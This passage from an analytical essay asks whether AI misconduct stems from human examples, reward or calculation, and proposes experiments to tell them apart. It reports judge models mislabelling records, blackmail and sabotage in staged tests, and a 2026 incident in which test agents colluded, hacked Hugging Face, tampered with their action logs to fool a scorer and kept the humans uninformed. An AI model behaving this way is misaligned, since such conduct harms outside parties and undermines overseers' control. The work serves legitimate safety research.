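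Other companies' models did this much less, but the records all concerned refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. This makes it unfair to compare companies, though the comparison within each model is sound.

A judge whose labels shape future models has some power, and these judges misused it in a recognisably human way, like an examiner who passes a failing student because the rule seems unjust. Lynch and colleagues varied what the label would do, but not whether anyone would check it. A test of accountability would keep the consequence the same and tell some judges that a person reviews every label. Post-training may also have caused this behaviour. Developers had trained these models to care about surveillance and the treatment of AI systems, and a model with stronger values has more reason to break a rule that conflicts with them.

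### Comparing training stages directly

So far the evidence about training stages comes from different models in different tests. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) compared two stages using the same set of situations involving rank. Models played both parts in conversations between pairs such as a principal and a teacher, or a head chef and a sous-chef.

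High-ranking speakers were more persuasive to all six main models. Models also complied with unsafe requests 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more often when the requester had a higher rank. People defer to authority too, so we would expect effects in this direction from models that learned from human text.

Vijjini and colleagues compared two models at two stages, first after training on example answers and then after further training on pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other. The table shows how many percentage points high rank added.

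| Model | Stage | Added persuasion | Added compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Example answers | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Preferred answers | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 32B | Example answers | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| OLMo 32B | Preferred answers | 2.9 | 0.6 |

The differences between stages were not statistically significant, and Vijjini and colleagues conclude that the effects come mainly from pretraining and the conversation itself. But they didn't test a base model. Both versions had already been through some post-training, and the example answers could have taught deference to authority just as well as pretraining could. The result suggests only that training on preferences did little to change these effects.

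The measurements are also rather noisy. For Llama 3.1 70B, Vijjini and colleagues report that rank added 2.1 points to unsafe compliance in one table and 1.1 in another. This 1.0-point difference is larger than the change between stages in either model.

More importantly, the experiment measured how people of low rank respond to those above them, such as whether a teacher obeys a harmful order. Studying weakened constraints means measuring how authority affects the person who holds it, in this case the principal. Reversing the test would be fairly easy, because the principal could allocate a budget or write a teacher's appraisal, with a school board reviewing the decision in half of the conversations.

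### Habits that come from reward

Reward could also make a model's behavior depend on oversight, even without human examples. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, free-ride more in public goods games, such as the common-fund game described earlier.

Human writing often praises people who do their share and scorns those who don't, so if reasoning makes a model contribute less, calculation seems a better explanation than imitation. An agent that calculates well should also contribute again once a manager can punish it. More reasoning could therefore make behaviour depend more on oversight and less on human examples.

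The argument isn't conclusive, because human text also includes economics textbooks, which explain that a self-interested player should contribute nothing. A model that reasons for longer may be more likely to draw on that lesson. Reasoning models can also differ from others in many ways besides reward. A fairer test would turn reasoning on and off in one model to measure the effect of calculation. It would then compare that model before and after reinforcement learning, with the amount of reasoning held fixed, to measure the effect of reward.

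Wang and colleagues tested reward more directly by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers in subjects such as health and car maintenance. It became broadly misaligned. The version without safety training was affected much more than the ordinary one, so earlier safety training gave some protection. They didn't find this protection when they trained GPT-4o on written examples.

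In this experiment, the model received only a score for each answer. No text in this training described a villain, yet the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, or to DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character that internet users invented to get around chatbots' rules. Reward apparently made the model draw on a character it had already learned.

Growth during training doesn't by itself show that a habit was learned from reward. I suggested earlier that such a habit should be weak in the base model and grow during training, but a character learned from text and then strengthened by reward would grow in the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers could look for the relevant features in the base model, or remove the text about such characters and repeat the training.

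A more realistic experiment had a different result. When Wang and colleagues rewarded models that found ways to cheat on real coding tasks, the models didn't become broadly malicious, but they did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. This misconduct, which matters most when nobody is checking, resembled the cheating that had been rewarded, so it is close to what we would expect from a habit learned through reward.

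### Running the same test at every stage

A better experiment would give the same situation to a base model, the finished assistant and versions saved during post-training. Suppose an agent keeps a charity's accounts and can hide its own mistake by changing an entry. In half the runs, a trustee reads the change log every evening, and in the other half, nobody has read it for a year. The trustee can only read the log, which keeps the difference in expected penalty between the two conditions as small as possible.

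Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so every version of the model should receive the same document to continue, such as a log of the agent's actions that stops just before the decision. The finished assistant should also be tested on the same situation in its normal format with working tools, since the format alone might change the result. Some runs should describe the agent as a human bookkeeper and others as an AI. Researchers should also ask each version whether anyone reads the log, because a model can't respond to a weakened constraint it hasn't detected.

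The quantity to compare is the gap in misconduct:

gap = rate when nobody reads the log − rate when the trustee does

As in the treasurer example, post-training could lower both rates and still leave one several times as high as the other, so the researchers should report both rates and the gap between them.

With invented gaps in percentage points, the main patterns would mean roughly the following.

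| Base model | After example answers | After training by reward | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 15 | Post-training left the pattern in place |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | Example answers removed it, at least in this situation |
| 15 | 2 | 12 | Reward brought it back or taught a similar habit |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | The example answers taught it |
| 0 | 0 | 12 | Reward taught it, or the model became able to see the opportunity |
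| 0 | 0 | 0 | The model doesn't respond to this cue |

The first pattern would be the best evidence for inheritance, especially if the gap were just as large in a version where the agent gained nothing by cheating. The replacement objection predicts the second pattern, but that pattern could also appear if post-training missed some situations and the test happened not to include them. The researchers would need to repeat the test in situations increasingly unlike those in post-training, such as managing a harbour or judging a competition. If the gap reappears as the situations become less familiar, post-training hid the inherited response without removing it.

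The fourth pattern needs a further check because the example answers may come from an earlier assistant, and researchers would then have to test that assistant in the same way. For the fifth, they could give the base model a few worked examples of how to edit the accounts. If it then started cheating when nobody read the log, it already had the tendency to cheat and had lacked only the skill.

Such a study needs more runs than most of the experiments described here. Suppose the base model's misconduct rises from 10% to 20% when nobody reads the log, and the assistant's rises from 5% to 10%. Researchers would need about 1,200 runs in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 5. Developers already save the intermediate versions, as Kutasov and colleagues' experiment shows, and outside researchers could start with open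 models such as OLMo.

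## Judging real incidents and the step from tests to real power

An experimenter can remove an auditor and see what changes. A real incident usually happens once, so investigators have no matching run in which the auditor stayed and have to work out the cause from what the agent wrote and did.

Lynch and colleagues face a similar problem with their simulated cases. They judge why a model acted by looking at what it seemed to believe, which alternatives it had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They also consider its written reasoning, but more cautiously.

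### The marks each explanation would leave

If we apply the same approach to real incidents, each explanation for misconduct predicts something different.

| Explanation | Stated reasons | Choice of targets | Conduct once noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of people | Excuses, such as that everyone does it | Money, credit, revenge, favours for friends | Plays it down, blames others or hides it from people |
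| Stories about AI | Survival, freedom, distrust of humans | Shutdown controls, copies of itself, the people who could stop it | Resists, escapes or pretends to submit |
| Calculation | Costs and benefits for its goal | Whatever serves the goal most cheaply | Stops if the misconduct no longer pays |
| Habit from reward | Scores and checks, or no reason at all | Graders, answers and loopholes, even when they gain it little | Looks for another route to the score |
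| Reaction to a test | Remarks that the scene looks staged | Whatever the scene seems to invite | Treats discovery as part of the exercise |

A single feature of an incident rarely settles whether a model is repeating a human pattern or calculating what serves its goal. Hiding evidence fits both explanations, since an embezzler does it and a calculating program would too if it helped. The most useful evidence is behavior that only one explanation fits.

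Lynch and colleagues mention a real case that is hard to interpret. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The attack looks like wounded pride, which would suggest that the agent was copying human examples, but it could also have been calculated, since it might have got the code accepted. If the agent had kept attacking him after the code no longer mattered, a copied grudge would be the better explanation.

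### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some agents instead broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions. The investigation was done for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

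Many of the agents had tasks that they probably could not complete. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

The agents soon worked out the hidden strings, but they believed an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail them for not using the specified weakness. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked so they could fool it. But OpenAI was not running this check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting the strings.

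Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
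| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. But Wijk and colleagues classified the motives using AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and did not have time to check the results closely. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Small differences in the table are therefore unreliable, though only a very large error would change which motive was most common.

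### People, machines or a score

The agents' choice of targets also suggests that they were trying to raise their score. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. With stolen credentials to a large company, the agents could have looked for many other things.

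The agents' response to losing access also fits. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the agents that were still running. A human intruder would probably suspect that someone had noticed. One agent thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another told the others that a credential had stopped working. This is only weak evidence about how agents behave once they are noticed, because these agents may not have realised that anyone had noticed them.

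The agents were much more concerned with automated checks than with people. At least 20% showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and in every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the aim was to fool the scorer. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, although a few gave harmful uploads innocent descriptions. They discussed the cheating openly in their written reasoning, which they made little effort to disguise.

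OpenAI's account of the training gives this explanation its strongest support. Cheating and probing off-limits systems both became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program. It found a way to copy the program instead, and training rewarded it for the result.

The grading made cheating attractive too. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), citing an article in *Fortune*, reports an analysis of the grading by Brad Knox and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve its task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. In the earlier comparison of gains and penalties, C was therefore zero, and any chance of success made cheating worth trying. An agent would cheat under these rules whether it calculated the payoff or followed a habit learned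 from reward. Habit better explains why many agents attacked a company without a clear idea of how this would help.

The agents showed few signs of imitating fictional AI. They did not try to prevent their own shutdown or turn against humanity. Some were excited to discover each other and wrote about "the collective", which sounds like science fiction, but they used the collective to pass an exam.

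Human text clearly influenced how the agents worked together. They set up mailboxes, appointed owners for shared projects, gave each other deadlines and vetoes, and apologised for false alarms. They very likely learned these office habits from people, either directly or through text written by earlier models. So reward may have given the agents their motive, which they then acted on largely in ways learned from human text.

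The agents in this incident expected a strict check of how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked an outside company to learn how to defeat that check. Being accountable to a scorer did not make them accountable to anyone else, and they might have stopped much sooner if they had expected no check. The incident therefore does not fit the simple idea that agents behave worse when they expect less checking.

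OpenAI later compared conditions directly. In early experiments, agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds, so the comparison suggests that clear instructions work. But OpenAI does not report varying who would read the agents' records, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accountability.

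This attack may also not be typical. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, and IBTimes UK reports that the complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control, of which OpenAI had made 27 public. No court has tested these claims. If they are right, most of the cases are not public, and they could look quite different from this one.

### Whether the agents joined in as people do

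People often find it easier to break a rule when others are already breaking it. One agent's reasoning about the attack sounds very similar: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours, over 90% quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

The agents also resembled colleagues who see wrongdoing and say nothing to outsiders. Many recognised that the attack was beyond their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. One thought it wasn't its job to report exposed credentials. Others took their concerns to the message board used by the agents involved in the attack.

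But the board's members did sometimes restrain one another. One agent considered writing to a researcher to request access to a dataset, and asked the others first. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had probably taken part in the attack. People in corrupt organisations also object to some kinds of wrongdoing while taking part in others, so this looks rather human.

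So many agents may have joined for other reasons. Nearly all of them were copies of the same model with the same kind of problem, so they could have reached the same decision separately. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. We would expect this if agents joined when the attack became promising, whatever their peers were doing.

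OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and it believes their habit of using unofficial channels grew out of that training. During training, the research model increasingly shared things it shouldn't have with other agents. If an agent helps a stranger because training rewarded teamwork, it isn't giving in to peer pressure in the human sense.

The agents were in some ways better group members than people are. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, and agents often shared discoveries when doing so brought them no clear benefit. Some volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks. We can't explain all of this by assuming that each agent pursued only its own score.

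Training on human text can explain part of the agents' behaviour. Agents that had already seen their hidden strings by an improper route believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. One concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another hesitated, and a third urged it to honour its promise for the sake of hundreds of others. The hesitant agent appears to have given in after reasoning that fairness required it to. That appeal would work on many people, though the agent also noted that its own chances were poor.

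The agent that proposed one series of these risky experiments later prepared an experiment of its own, then removed it because the risk to its score outweighed what the others would learn. A human leader who asks for sacrifices but makes none might reason similarly. But the agent had a fair point, since the group already had most of the information it needed.

An experiment could separate conformity from calculation by recreating the message board. Some agents would read that three others had joined an attack, and some would read that three hundred had. Both groups would get the same information about what the attack might achieve. If many more agents joined in the second case, they would be responding to the size of the crowd. The researchers would also need a version in which most of the others had refused.

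### When a model says that a scenario is real

The Hugging Face agents knew they were taking a test, and at least some recognised that the company they were attacking was real. Researchers usually worry about a simpler case, in which a model behaves well because it thinks the whole scene is staged.

The most quoted figures come from the 2025 blackmail study by Lynch and others. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being evaluated.

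The result could have at least two explanations. The model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is watching, since a model that suspects a test should expect researchers to read everything it writes. It may also behave worse when it has more to gain. If the company is imaginary, the executive can't replace the model and blackmail can't save it. In the comparison of gains and penalties, suspecting a test lowers G along with any change in p, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

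The researchers also let the model state its own belief about the situation instead of assigning one at random, so something else could have caused both the belief and the conduct. Suppose that in 700 of 1,000 runs the model plays a reckless character who always treats the scene as real and blackmails 65% of the time. In the other 300 runs it plays a careful character who says the scene is a test half the time and blackmails 6% of the time, whether or not it says so.

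| Invented figures | Runs | Blackmail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it was real | 850 | 455 + 9 = 464 | 54.6% |
| Said it was a test | 150 | 9 | 6.0% |

These rates are almost the same as the reported ones, even though neither character's beliefs affect its behavior in this example. The rates depend on which character the model plays. The model could also have chosen blackmail first and then called the situation real to match that choice.

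In newer results, the pattern does not appear in every model. In the simulated laboratory described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it suspected a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. Lynch and colleagues call this weak evidence either way. Gemini also suspected a test more often than any other model they ran, so perhaps whatever made it suspicious also encouraged the sabotage.

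A better experiment would vary the two conditions separately. The researchers would tell the model whether its actions will affect real people and, independently, whether anyone will review its record. If misconduct rose when the model was told that nobody would review its record, with the stakes held the same, then a lack of accountability would matter. The researchers would also have to check whether the model believed what it was told.

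### Extrapolating to power that no test can offer

The most important situation is one in which an AI system could overpower the people who oversee it. No model has had that option in any published incident or test. The Hugging Face agents controlled other people's machines for a day or two, but OpenAI could still shut them down.

Safety training can't include a case where the model really could overpower its developer. The developer can stage one, but if the developer can take the option back afterwards, it isn't real. If the option were real and the model took it, the developer could not train the model further.

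This matters only if the model can tell real power from staged power. If it can't, it will act the same way in both cases, and good training on staged cases would be enough. But real power is easier to verify than a description of it. An agent with control of a bank account can move some money and see whether it arrives. The Hugging Face agents tested credentials before they told the other agents about them. Staging power that survives such checks will probably get harder as models become more capable.

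One view is that if the model recognises the situation as new, the pretraining prior matters most, as it seems to have done in the gaps in Claude's safety training. There is plenty of text about people with unchecked power, and much of it describes abuse. Text about an AI in that position is mostly fiction, which rarely shows an AI gaining control and carrying on with its job because that story has little conflict. Both kinds of text would push a model towards abusing power, so the dispute about which one models imitate matters less here than elsewhere.

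The Assistant's good record may not help much either. In the treasurer example, an opportunist misuses money 10% of the time when somebody checks, and a scrupulous person does so 1% of the time. Twenty honest decisions in a row would divide the odds that the treasurer is an opportunist by (0.99 ÷ 0.90)²⁰, or about 6.7. But an opportunist who is always honest when somebody checks would pass all twenty as easily as a scrupulous person.

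The other view is that a well-established character carries over into new situations. Claude's training on ethical advice and on stories about kind AIs carried over to situations that tempted it. If post-training selects a character who cares about the people it serves, that is a reason to expect the character to go on caring after the model gains power. Human text also describes people like this. George Washington gave up command of his army when he might have kept it, and writers have praised him for it ever since.

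A defender of this view can add that some guidance carries over to new situations. Honest people don't need to be taught separately not to rob each kind of safe. The advice experiment suggests that models can also learn something more general than a list of cases.

Still, the improvements have so far carried over only to other staged situations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvements held up poorly in unfamiliar ones. A real chance to escape all oversight would differ more from training than any of these staged situations did. It seems fair to expect good character to carry over to some extent, but nobody has a sound basis for saying how far.

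The Hugging Face attack gives each side a little support. Agents that gained real control over another company's systems mostly kept to their original narrow aim, and one avoided deleting or restarting machines because it saw ethical risks. That counts against the idea that power quickly gives a model new ambitions. But ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents from taking part, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have behaved worse if their task had called for it.

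### What Claude's constitution says about power

If text about a trustworthy AI with power is scarce, a developer can write some. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude is partly an attempt to do this.

Most of what Claude's constitution says about power concerns people seeking it, not Claude. It says Claude should refuse to help any person or group take power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Until now, it points out, seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. If Claude is persuaded by an argument for helping someone gain great power, it should suspect that somebody has manipulated it.

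Under the constitution, Claude also shouldn't seek or keep power without authorisation. It should use the power it has with restraint, decline power it ought not to have, and cooperate with people who oversee or revoke its power. It should also be wary of how power can distort judgement. This wariness treats the human pattern as one that could apply to Claude. Lynch and colleagues quote a line from the constitution that calls for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed".

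This guidance is sensible, and the drop in blackmail after training on documents about the constitution gives some reason to think it could work. But the advice on holding power is short and general, and Berglund and colleagues' results suggest that a few sentences would have little effect unless Anthropic expanded them into many varied documents.

The constitution can state that Claude would hand back power, but it can't cite an example of an AI that had a real choice and did so. A model could also learn that description well and still not act on it. The Claude models that mislabelled records while acting as judges misused even the little power they had.

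Anthropic could measure the effect by training two copies of a model, one with the material on power and one without. It could then give each copy control over a small budget, then a department, then the system that records the copy's actions. If the two copies differed more as the stakes rose, that would suggest the material helps where training on ordinary tasks does not. The highest level would have to be simulated.
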